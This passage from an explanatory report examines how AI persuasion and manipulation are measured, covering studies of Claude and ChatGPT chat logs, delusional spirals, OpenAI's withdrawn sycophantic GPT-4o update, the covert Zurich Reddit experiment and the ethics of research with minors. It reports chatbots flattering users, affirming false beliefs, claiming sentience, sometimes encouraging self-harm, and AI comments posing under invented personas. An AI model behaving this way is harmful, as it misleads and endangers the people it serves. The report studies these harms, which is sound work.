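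The manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro use methods from Akbulut and colleagues. An odds ratio of 2.10 for changing sides on a policy, measured against flip cards among paid volunteers, doesn't measure how many people a propagandist could reach or how long they would stay persuaded. Someone therefore has to use judgement to decide what such results imply about large-scale harm. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version of the framework overall but criticises its reliance on Google's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

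The threshold also covers only harm by people who deliberately misuse a model. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it because users rate that behaviour highly would not qualify, since nobody is misusing it. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings their method does not yet cover.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act and its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues explain, Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative practices, including "subliminal techniques" and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

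Developers can't easily test for the significant harm that Article 5 requires. Before release they can reliably observe how a model behaves, but a high rate of guilt trips doesn't establish that anyone will suffer significant harm. Experiments with people give more direct evidence of harm, but for ethical reasons they measure only mild outcomes, such as a small donation or a risky choice with imaginary money. Akbulut and colleagues defend using such outcomes partly by arguing that a small harm to each person could become a large one across a society. Article 5 also covers harm that is likely but hasn't occurred, so these experiments could still support a case.

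## Evidence from deployed systems

Chat logs can show how often people encounter flattery or manipulation in daily use of a model, which tests before release cannot. They also record what people do when they aren't being paid to take part in a study. But researchers reading logs rarely know what users believed beforehand. The two largest analyses described here come from teams led by AI developers, which hold the data and have an interest in the results.

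### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions that should reflect their values, as when someone has Claude write every message to a new partner and sends each one unchanged.

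Language models did most of the reading, to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk, and for warning signs such as attachment and vulnerability. When it rated a risk moderate or higher, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

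| What the researchers counted | Share of conversations | Number per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort reality | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability | About 0.3% | About 300,000 |

The risk depended heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so a chatbot that people use mainly for companionship could have a much higher overall rate.

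When Claude distorted reality, it usually agreed with what users already believed and rarely invented facts. Users often asked for this agreement and then built on it.

Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. Small errors also matter because severe cases are rare. If Opus wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported rate for reality distortion.

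Other errors would make the rates too low. The first screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and people who regret taking advice may not return to the same conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, though false alarms could offset some of the missed cases. They advise against treating any of the rates as precise.

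The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common, especially from about June 2025, even within the riskiest subjects. But people who leave ratings are not a random sample of users. If better models make fewer obvious errors for users to complain about, personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations even if they are no more common overall.

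Users gave a thumbs up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. They were also more likely to give one when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. They gave well below average ratings to conversations that had led them to act against their values, often with signs of regret.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 3 million conversations from late 2024 onwards. The researchers used 25 classifiers, prompts that have a language model answer a question about a text, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. They compared randomly chosen users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken interface, with people who had been among that mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

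About 6,000 of the heavy users held most of their conversations in English. Most classifiers rarely or never flagged the conversations of most of these users. Emotional content was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use mostly stayed level or fell, but it rose in a small group. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

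The researchers had checked the classifiers against only a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as a description of broad patterns. The study included only English conversations, so it provides little evidence about emotional use outside the English-speaking world.

Comparing users who chose voice with users who chose text can mislead about the effect of voice. In an earlier sample of about 399,000 conversations, most classifiers found emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT, which assigned people to use voice at random, found no clear evidence that speaking to a chatbot makes people more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice.

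### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's false beliefs grow over a long conversation with a chatbot that encourages them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some participants answered a public survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation.

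Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages using a list of 28 behaviours. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as presenting the chatbot as sentient. After either side expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people in a conversation, but people who already expect to talk for a long time may also be more likely to start talking romantically.

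The figures for sycophancy are harder to interpret. The paper gives the sycophantic share of the chatbots' messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. The category also includes summaries of what the user has just said, which are common in harmless conversations too.

Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help after 56.4% of the confirmed suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two conflicting rates of encouragement, 17% and a third.

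On a sample of messages covering all 28 behaviours, agreement between Gemini and the majority of human raters was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.61. Agreement varied widely between behaviours and was 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities.

The study cannot show how common spirals are, because the researchers looked for people who had experienced them and excluded logs without signs of delusion. It also had no comparison group. To test whether the chatbots behaved differently in the harmful cases, researchers could collect logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, then have raters label both sets without knowing which was which.

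*DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Its 677 conversation histories let researchers compare models in the same situations. Current models still showed behaviours associated with spirals. However, earlier chatbots wrote the replies in those histories, so with a newer one the conversation might not have reached the same point.

### Beliefs before and after

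At best, a chat log gives a rough measure of what a user believes after a conversation, without the earlier measure or control group that an experiment would have. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her neighbours are spying on her, it agrees, and she replies that it has opened her eyes. The log would look the same if she had only a faint suspicion beforehand, if she was testing the chatbot, or if she was already certain and the chatbot changed little. It also wouldn't show whether she had dismissed the idea by the next morning.

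Linking logs to surveys can fill some of the gaps in the logs. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses to a survey on the ChatGPT website and could match them to users' accounts. People who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with emotional content, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting something real. But only about 400 respondents had held enough of their conversations in English for the analysis. The researchers also ran the survey only once, so it could not measure change.

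A better design would be to ask a random sample of consenting users about particular beliefs, then ask them again some weeks later. If the company had also randomly assigned them different versions of its chatbot, any difference between the groups' beliefs would be a treatment effect. Phang and colleagues say such experiments on emotional wellbeing should include only users who know about them and have chosen to take part.

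Users can also donate their complete chat histories to researchers outside the company and explain what was happening in their lives. In the study of delusional spirals, journalists had corroborated events that some participants described, and interviews in a separate study matched the logs. Donors may still leave out embarrassing conversations, and people with dramatic stories may be more willing to volunteer. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, so that researchers can look for early warning signs.

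### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies already test versions of their chatbots on real users. In an A/B test, some people receive a new version, and the company compares their ratings and use with those of people who have the old one. OpenAI did this before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and the results supported releasing the update.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that the company released over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

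The update added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

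The A/B test involved real people using the product in their own way, but it measured their approval, which a sycophantic model is good at getting. A larger test with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident. The company needed a test that a sycophantic model would fail, such as counting how often the model sides with people who have clearly behaved badly. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

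Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and is of a kind developers use in training, would favour disempowering replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. Optimising for predicted preferences therefore does not always make the problem worse, but developers cannot rely on it to correct the problem.

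OpenAI could also have used the release to measure influence, since users had not chosen the new version and it was available for only a few days. The company could have compared how people described their quarrels and decisions before, during and after the release. Its account includes no estimate of how the update affected users' beliefs or behaviour.

### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Members can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling the forum's members or moderators. The researchers reviewed the comments before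 posting them.

Researchers posted 1,783 AI comments on Reddit, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the invented personas included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of sexual assault. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. It also reports the main claim in the researchers' draft, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often they changed people's minds.

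Deltas have two advantages as a measure. Members aren't paid to award them, and they could not try to please researchers they didn't know were there. But a raw comparison between the AI's comments and ordinary ones is unfair, because human members choose which discussions to join and may write only one line. The AI could also invent personal experience that an honest person might not have, so part of its advantage may have come from lying. People who post on this forum have asked to hear opposing views, so they may be easier to persuade than people elsewhere.

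Members had no chance to refuse, and some may have confided in a fictitious counsellor. Reddit banned the accounts. The university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning.

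The researchers decided not to publish, so the claimed advantage comes only from an unreviewed draft. They could have recruited forum members who agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI, then told them afterwards which ones were AI-written. Members would have been warier, but an AI label did not detectably reduce persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

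### Reach and strength of effect

The effect of a persuasive chatbot on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches:

average change = share of people reached × average effect on those people.

A chatbot that moves 50% of people by 1 point shifts the average by 0.5 points, five times the 0.1-point shift from one that moves 1% of people by 10 points.

Simon argues that getting people's attention is now much harder than persuading them. He accepts the experimental evidence that chatbots can change minds, but the researchers in those experiments paid for attention. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Generating the text costs very little, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests that reaching people accounts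 for most of the expense.

One reply is that far more people now use chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and 500 million in April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By October it had more than 800 million, a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite. Many of these people only want help with a spreadsheet or an essay, so a chatbot influences far fewer people than it could.

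The number of people affected over time also depends on whether the same people keep having these conversations. Suppose 1% of people have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot each month. If they are a random 1% each month, about 11% of people will have had at least one such conversation after a year. If they are always the same people, the figure is still 1%, and the total effect depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has established. Emotional use, at least, seems closer to the second case, judging by the ChatGPT logs.

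A stronger reply is that the company behind a popular assistant already has people's attention. Users bring their questions to the assistant unprompted, whereas a campaign has to get strangers to start a conversation. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in two days without having to persuade anyone to try it. Simon's argument is therefore convincing for campaigns and scammers, but much less so for a developer whose assistant leans slightly to one side on a question millions of people ask.

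Average change is also a poor measure of rare but severe harm. If a chatbot with 800 million users seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, it would harm 80,000 people, but the average wellbeing of its users would hardly change.

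## Why effects on children and adolescents are hard to measure

The most precise estimates of AI persuasion come from experiments in which thousands of paid adults consented for themselves and then talked to a chatbot. Researchers who want a comparable estimate for 13-year-olds face stricter ethical rules, smaller samples and answers that are harder to interpret. Some of these difficulties only make the estimate less certain, but others bias it, and collecting more data won't remove the bias.

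### Permission, assent and risk

In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets rules for the research on children that it conducts or supports. Under its *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017), a parent or guardian must normally give permission, and a child who is capable of assent must also give it. Assent means actively agreeing, so failing to object is not enough. In guidance for researchers, HHS says that a child's refusal normally prevails even if the parents have given permission. HHS's *Final Rule Amending Subparts B, C, and D* (2024) made no substantive changes to these protections.

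A short experiment with adults can avoid much of the review process. HHS (2020) exempts research on "benign behavioral interventions" only if the participants are adults and the interventions are brief, harmless and unlikely to have a significant lasting effect. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that a review board gave this exemption to a pilot study of Sona, an AI wellness chatbot, in December 2025. A study of 15-year-olds could not have qualified, because federal rules bar the exemption for research on children (eCFR, *Title 45*, as of June 2026).

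The exemption covers a study that misleads participants about its purpose only if they agree in advance to be misled or kept unaware. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) also counts withholding part of a study's aims as deception, and its approved procedure is for adults. The British Psychological Society, quoted by the University of St Andrews, considers deception inappropriate if participants are likely to feel uncomfortable or angry, or to object, when they learn of it. A 12-year-old could well react in all these ways on learning that an AI system had deceived her.

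If researchers tell a child that a chatbot will try to change her mind, she may guess which answer they want. The Society for Research in Child Development (SRCD) warns that young children "may defer to authority" when adults ask them to take part. They may also defer when adults ask what they think. Either tendency could inflate a treatment effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by having someone other than a teacher run the session, and by giving the control group an equally purposeful conversation about something else.

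The rules also limit how harmful a test can be. A study is allowed if it has minimal risk, meaning that its likely harms and discomforts are no greater than those of daily life or routine examinations. A riskier study is acceptable if each child could benefit directly and the benefit justifies the risk. If the children would not benefit directly, the risk can be only slightly above minimal, and the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about a disorder or condition they have. A test of whether a manipulative chatbot harms healthy children would be hard to fit into these categories. If it didn't fit, the HHS Secretary could still approve it after consulting experts and giving the public a chance to comment.

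Researchers could argue that a flattering chatbot carries minimal risk because teenagers already use such chatbots every day. A review board could reply that nobody yet knows how much harm this daily use does, so it can't be used as a benchmark for safety. In practice, researchers will mostly test mild flattery, and their estimates will be of little use for predicting the effects of severe flattery.

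Parental permission also changes who takes part. Suppose a chatbot moves children by 3 points if their parents return the form and by 6 points if they don't, and 40% of parents return it. The experiment will find an effect of 3 points, although the average for all the children is 4.8. Random assignment can't correct this, because it happens only after the forms come back. Reminders help, and a board can sometimes waive permission. The University of Kentucky (2025) lists the conditions for one such waiver: the research must pose no more than minimal risk, must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and must be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers must also give participants relevant information afterwards where appropriate. Slow replies from parents probably don't make the research impracticable.

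### Recruitment and age

Researchers usually recruit adults for experiments through online survey panels, which generally don't accept minors. Most researchers who study minors therefore recruit them through parents or schools. A school has to agree to the research before its pupils can agree to take part, and for research in public schools, Oregon State University also requires a letter of support from the district.

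For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Qiu, Wang and colleagues approached four secondary schools in Shanghai through personal contacts, and three agreed. Teachers passed the survey to parents, and pupils could take part only with their parents' consent. The team sent out 213 questionnaires and analysed 152, from pupils with an average age of about 16. They discarded the rest, which came from pupils who had never used a chatbot, had failed an attention check or had given the same answer to nearly every question. Shanghai is a centre of Chinese AI development, so its pupils may know chatbots better than pupils elsewhere. A random sample of schools across several regions would be more representative, but schools that agree to take part may still differ from those that refuse.

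Researchers who recruit online may not know how old their participants are. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, users aged 13 to 15 had to confirm online that they had a parent's consent, while those aged 16 and 17 could consent for themselves. The survey was anonymous, so a 14-year-old could claim to be 16 to avoid asking a parent.

When participants misstate their ages, age groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a chatbot moves minors by 10 points and adults by 4, but a fifth of the people in each group belong in the other. The measured effects would then be 8.8 and 5.2 points, and the difference between them would shrink from 6 points to 3.6. Schools can confirm ages from their records. In online studies, researchers can ask for a birth date and, much later in the survey, a school year. This would catch careless answers, but someone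 determined to lie could still give a birth date and school year that match.

### What the answers mean

To answer on a scale from 0 to 100, people have to place their opinion between two extremes. A young child may treat the scale as a yes-or-no question and always choose one end. A small shift from mild disagreement to mild agreement would then register as 100 points, and a shift from mild to strong agreement wouldn't register at all. If half the children choose 0 and half choose 100, the standard deviation is 50 points. A typical standard deviation for adults is 25 points, so a study would need four times as many children as adults for the same precision.

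Simpler wording and fewer options help young people answer questionnaires. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for a chatbot trial in Hong Kong, specifies a youth version of a health questionnaire, with questions about "looking after myself" instead of self-care and three possible answers to each. But if children and adults answer differently worded questions, researchers can't be sure that a difference in their answers is due to age.

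Older pupils also have difficulty with questionnaires. Qiu and colleagues tested a 102-item questionnaire on 14 teenagers, and most found it overwhelming. Several also struggled with questions about religion and dating, which had little to do with their lives. The team cut the questionnaire to 50 items, but a few pupils in the next pilot still lost patience. Two others rated chatbots partly on how good they expected them to become, so in the final version the team told pupils to consider only their current experience.

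The 152 pupils also rated their own AI literacy, on items such as whether they could master AI skills. Qiu and colleagues expected pupils with higher literacy to trust chatbots more, but the correlation was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance. The researchers then interviewed 15 experienced users. Most said they understood AI reasonably well, but when the interviewers asked how it worked, they could describe only what it did, such as chatting or answering questions. Qiu and colleagues concluded that pupils had overrated their literacy and that this had hidden the true relationship between literacy and trust.

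This is plausible, but the team did not test pupils' knowledge, so nobody knows how large the error was. The interviewees were also nearly two years older on average than the full sample. Overrating would weaken the correlation only if some pupils overrated themselves more than others, because adding one point to every pupil's score would leave it unchanged. For example, if self-rated literacy has a correlation of 0.5 with real literacy, and the errors are unrelated to trust, a true correlation of 0.2 between literacy and trust will appear as 0.1. With 152 pupils, the observed correlation of 0.10 is compatible with values from about −0.06 to 0.26, so there may have been little relationship for overrating to hide.

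The literacy scale had good internal consistency, meaning that pupils answered related questions in similar ways. But pupils who overrate themselves on every question also answer consistently, so consistency doesn't show that the self-ratings are accurate. Comparing the self-ratings with scores on a short quiz with right and wrong answers would show which pupils overrate themselves.

The word "trust" was also ambiguous. Qiu and colleagues think the pupils answered the trust questions with schoolwork in mind, since that was mostly what they used chatbots for. One 16-year-old said that if she was unsure of a multiple-choice answer and the chatbot gave a different one, she would believe the chatbot. Believing a chatbot's answer is very different from confiding in it, but both could raise her trust score. Separate questions about homework, health and friendships would show which kind of trust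 a pupil has.

Some questions are too sensitive to ask in a classroom. In the trial reported in *Brief Web-Based Psychological Intervention for Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese Adolescents*, researchers removed the item on suicide and self-harm from the questionnaire used to screen pupils. A study that leaves out such questions can't detect an effect on the most serious outcomes. Researchers could ask these questions privately, with a clinician available, but this would cost more and reach fewer pupils.

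### Growing up during the study

Children's beliefs change as they get older, whether or not they use chatbots. Suppose trust in chatbots falls by 5 points over a school year among 12-year-olds overall, but by only 2 points among those who used a particular chatbot. A before-and-after comparison of the users alone would suggest that the chatbot made them more sceptical, although their trust fell by 3 points less than other children's. A randomised control group solves this problem if the two groups have a similar mix of ages. A few months' difference in age can matter, so researchers should record age in months and adjust for it.

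A trial that lasts a few weeks can't measure how a chatbot affects children over several years, even if it has a control group. The chatbot might only bring forward a change that every child would eventually have made, so that a difference between the groups at 13 disappears by 15. Other effects might appear only later, when a teenager is settling on political views or deciding whom to trust. Researchers can measure early signs, such as whether a pupil asks a chatbot before asking a friend, but they then have to assume that these signs predict the later outcome.

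Researchers can test that assumption by following pupils for years, but some pupils will drop out. If 10% of those remaining leave each year, 59% are left after five years, and those who leave may be the ones whose lives have changed most. The chatbot will also have changed by then. Researchers can at least contact everyone, including pupils who stopped using the chatbot, and analyse them in the groups they were randomly assigned to, so that the comparison still reflects that assignment.

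### Parents, classmates and sample size

Parents can influence both how much a child uses chatbots and what the child thinks of them. Some of the pupils Qiu and colleagues interviewed had strict limits on device use, and most said that parents and teachers encouraged them to use AI for learning. A father who restricts his son's phone may also tell him that chatbots are unreliable. The son will then use them little and trust them little, even if using them has no effect on trust. Randomly assigning chatbot use removes this confounding. Parents can still affect a child's answers if they can read them, so Yang and colleagues promised pupils that parents and teachers would have no access.

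If researchers randomly assign individual pupils, someone in the chatbot group may repeat the chatbot's arguments to a classmate in the control group. Assigning whole classes reduces this problem but requires a much larger sample.

An illustrative calculation shows how much larger. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance, or 80% power, of detecting an effect of 3 points, and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they need

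people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1,090.

Pupils in the same class share teachers, friends and sometimes opinions, so 25 classmates provide less information than 25 strangers. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in answers that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and every class has 25 pupils, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2,

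which raises the number per group to about 2,400, or 96 classes.

Assigning pupils individually instead of by class or school may not reduce the sample needed. If a third of the effect reaches control pupils through their friends, a true effect of 3 points would appear as a difference of 2 points between the groups. Detecting that smaller difference would take 2.25 times as many pupils, and the estimate would still be too low.

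Testing whether a chatbot affects younger pupils more than older ones is even harder. Splitting the sample into two equal age groups doubles the variance of the estimated effect in each group, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Detecting an age difference as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times.

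| Illustrative aim | Pupils assigned individually | Classes of 25 assigned together |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a 3-point effect | About 2,200 in total | About 4,800 in total |
| Detect a 3-point difference between two age groups | About 8,700 in total | About 19,200 in total |

Adjusting for first ratings, as adult experiments do, would cut the number of people needed per group from 1,090 to about 390 if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.8. But children may answer less consistently than adults, which would lower the correlation. If it were 0.5, each group would need about 820.

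### Why young adults are a poor substitute

Adult panels include people aged 18 to 24, but researchers cannot assume that younger teenagers respond in much the same way or only slightly more strongly. Suppose an experiment finds effects of 5 points at age 40, 6 at 30 and 7 at 20. A straight line through these points predicts 7.7 at 13, but the experiment provides no evidence that the trend continues below 18. Younger teenagers may know less about a subject and be easier to persuade, or they may lose interest after two messages and hardly change.

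Adolescents and young adults also live in different circumstances. Most 13-year-olds live with parents who can take away their phone, and they spend the day with classmates who may use the same chatbot. A 20-year-old on a survey panel has chosen to answer questions for money. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, today's 20-year-olds were about 16 and today's 12-year-olds were about eight, and this difference in experience might matter even if age itself did not.

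Patterns can change within adolescence too. Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between social anxiety and trust in AI in their whole sample. But among older pupils, the more anxious ones trusted AI less, and this relationship became statistically significant at about 16 and a half. Among younger pupils the estimated relationship was the reverse, though this could be due to chance. The researchers looked at age only after finding generally weak correlations, so the pattern needs confirming. If it is real, a study limited to 17-year-olds would have been misleading about 14-year-olds, even though they are much closer in age to 17-year-olds than many young adults are.

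### Designs that suit minors

Researchers can test persuasion with little risk by using facts that don't matter. A chatbot could tell a child that an invented animal sleeps in rivers, and researchers could later ask the child where it sleeps. No child can already know the answer, and believing it for ten minutes does no harm. Before the child leaves, the researchers explain that the animal isn't real and check that the child has understood. Pretending that the animal exists is still deception by Oxford's definition. Telling children at the start that it is imaginary avoids this, but then they may just be going along with a story. Even if they believe the animal is real, accepting a claim about it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a claim about a friend.

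If researchers suspect that a feature is harmful, they can test it by removing it instead of adding it. For example, to test whether constant compliments keep teenagers talking to a chatbot late into the night, they could recruit teenagers whose chatbot already compliments them and switch the compliments off for a random half. Nobody would receive more flattery than before. However, this measures only the effect of removal on existing users. If the compliments helped to form a habit that no longer depends on them, removing them might change little, and researchers could wrongly conclude that they had been harmless. The researchers would also need the company's cooperation, or a chatbot of their own that teenagers were willing to use instead.

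Studying parent-and-child pairs can make age comparisons more precise. Researchers randomly assign each pair to a chatbot conversation or a control conversation, which parent and child have separately. They then test whether the gap between parent's and child's answers differs between the two groups. Family members tend to resemble each other, so this gap varies less than it would between strangers. If their answers correlate at 0.4, the illustrative age comparison would need about 5,200 people (2,600 pairs) instead of 8,700. But parents differ from their children in generation as well as age, and they may not be typical of other adults.

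Short, repeated surveys suit pupils who lose patience with long ones. Instead of asking 50 questions at once, researchers could ask three a week for four weeks and average the answers. If scores from any two weeks have a correlation of 0.6, the four-week average has 30% less variance than a single week's score. The weekly answers also show when a change began. But asking a teenager every Friday whether she relies on a chatbot may make her worry about it, so some pupils should answer only at the beginning and the end, for comparison.

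Teenagers can donate existing chat logs, as participants in the study of delusional spirals did, without being exposed to anything new. Edge Hill University states that children in the UK can consent to the processing of their own personal data from the age of 13, but adds that their ability to decide about research depends on more than age. A study may also need a parent's permission, and the parent may want to read the logs before approving the donation. Teenagers with the most sensitive conversations would then be the least likely to take part, and researchers would underestimate how common those conversations are. Researchers could let donors delete passages before anyone else sees them, keeping no record of the deleted text except how much each person removed.

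### A trial that aims to help

Review boards do approve chatbot studies with minors when the aim is to help them. For example, *Building EVA (Educación, Vinculación, y Autoayuda)* describes the development of a chatbot to support adolescents in Peru who have HIV and symptoms of depression. Participants under 18 gave assent, and their guardians gave consent.

For their Hong Kong trial, Yang and colleagues expect to recruit 330 pupils aged 10 to 19 who screen positive for addiction to gaming or social media. For five weeks, half will receive weekly educational material over WhatsApp. The other half will receive the same material and a chatbot that judges how ready they are to change and tries to strengthen their motivation, which counts as persuasion by Akbulut and colleagues' definition.

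A university ethics committee approved the trial, with safeguards that address several of its risks. Pupils and parents consent in writing, and the random assignment is explained to them. The control group gets something useful. Trained staff check for questions every 12 hours, and pupils can refuse to take part without consequences. These safeguards would also suit a study of chatbot influence in general, but pupils would not be expected to benefit if the chatbot were meant to make them more dependent on it.

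The trial is also too small to reliably detect the 3-point effect in the illustrative calculation, which equals 0.12 standard deviations. Yang and colleagues calculated that 64 pupils per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and with all 330 pupils they could detect one of about 0.31. They plan to assign pupils individually, so friends in different groups could show each other their phones, which would make the chatbot look less effective than it is. The researchers say that both groups will receive equal attention, but the chatbot group will spend an extra 10 to 15 minutes a week on its modules, which may account for some of any benefit.

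Pupils will answer questions about their gaming, social media use, mood, sedentary habits and other topics before the programme, at the end and three months later. The planned outcomes do not include reliance on the chatbot, though a few more questions at the last follow-up would measure it.

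## Experiments with children and adolescents

Most experiments with children test whom they believe, not whether an AI system can change their minds. Those with younger children have mainly used small humanoid robots that recite prepared lines. Experiments with chatbots are newer and mostly involve older children, who either say which source they would ask or rate conversations they have read but not taken part in.

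### The selective trust task

In a selective trust task, a child sees how accurate two informants have been and then decides which of them to believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version, in which the informants are people. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes one with two robots that differ only in colour:

1. The child watches a video in which a woman asks the robots to name familiar objects, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear. One robot gets every name right and the other gets every name wrong.
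2. The child sees an unfamiliar object and says which robot they would ask for its name.
3. Each robot gives the object a different made-up name, such as "gobi" or "danu".
4. The child says which name is right.

The researchers vary which colour of robot is accurate, so a child's preference for one colour can't produce the result. Children who ignore accuracy will choose the accurate robot about half the time, so the researchers look for a rate reliably above 50%. *Shall I Trust You?* cites early research with human informants in which 4-year-olds preferred the accurate informant but 3-year-olds did not.

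Nobody has heard of a gobi, so the child has no earlier belief for the robot to change. The task therefore tests trust in a source well, but it is a poor guide to persuasion.

### A partner that starts to make mistakes

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tested what happens when a reliable partner becomes unreliable. 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults each played an online game with one partner, either a young woman or a robot, shown in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, participants saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names. The partner suggested a name, the participant chose one, and the game showed whether each of them was right.

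The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each mistake, it admitted the error, admitted it and apologised, or gloated that it had given the wrong name on purpose. These three responses and two kinds of partner made six conditions, and the ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results among them. Someone who ignored the partner would choose its suggestion about 33% of the time.

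| Point in the game | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, before any feedback | 61% with the woman, 62% with the robot | 82% with the woman, 80% with the robot |
| Round 6, after one mistake | 57% to 68% | 75% to 96% |
| Round 7, after two mistakes | 7% to 43% | 39% to 64% |
| Round 8, after three mistakes | 11% to 25% | 32% to 46% |

Older children followed the partner less than younger children did, both before and after the mistakes began. Flanagan and colleagues also calculated how much each person's rate of following fell after the first mistake. It fell by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. The drop among the youngest children did not differ detectably from that in either group.

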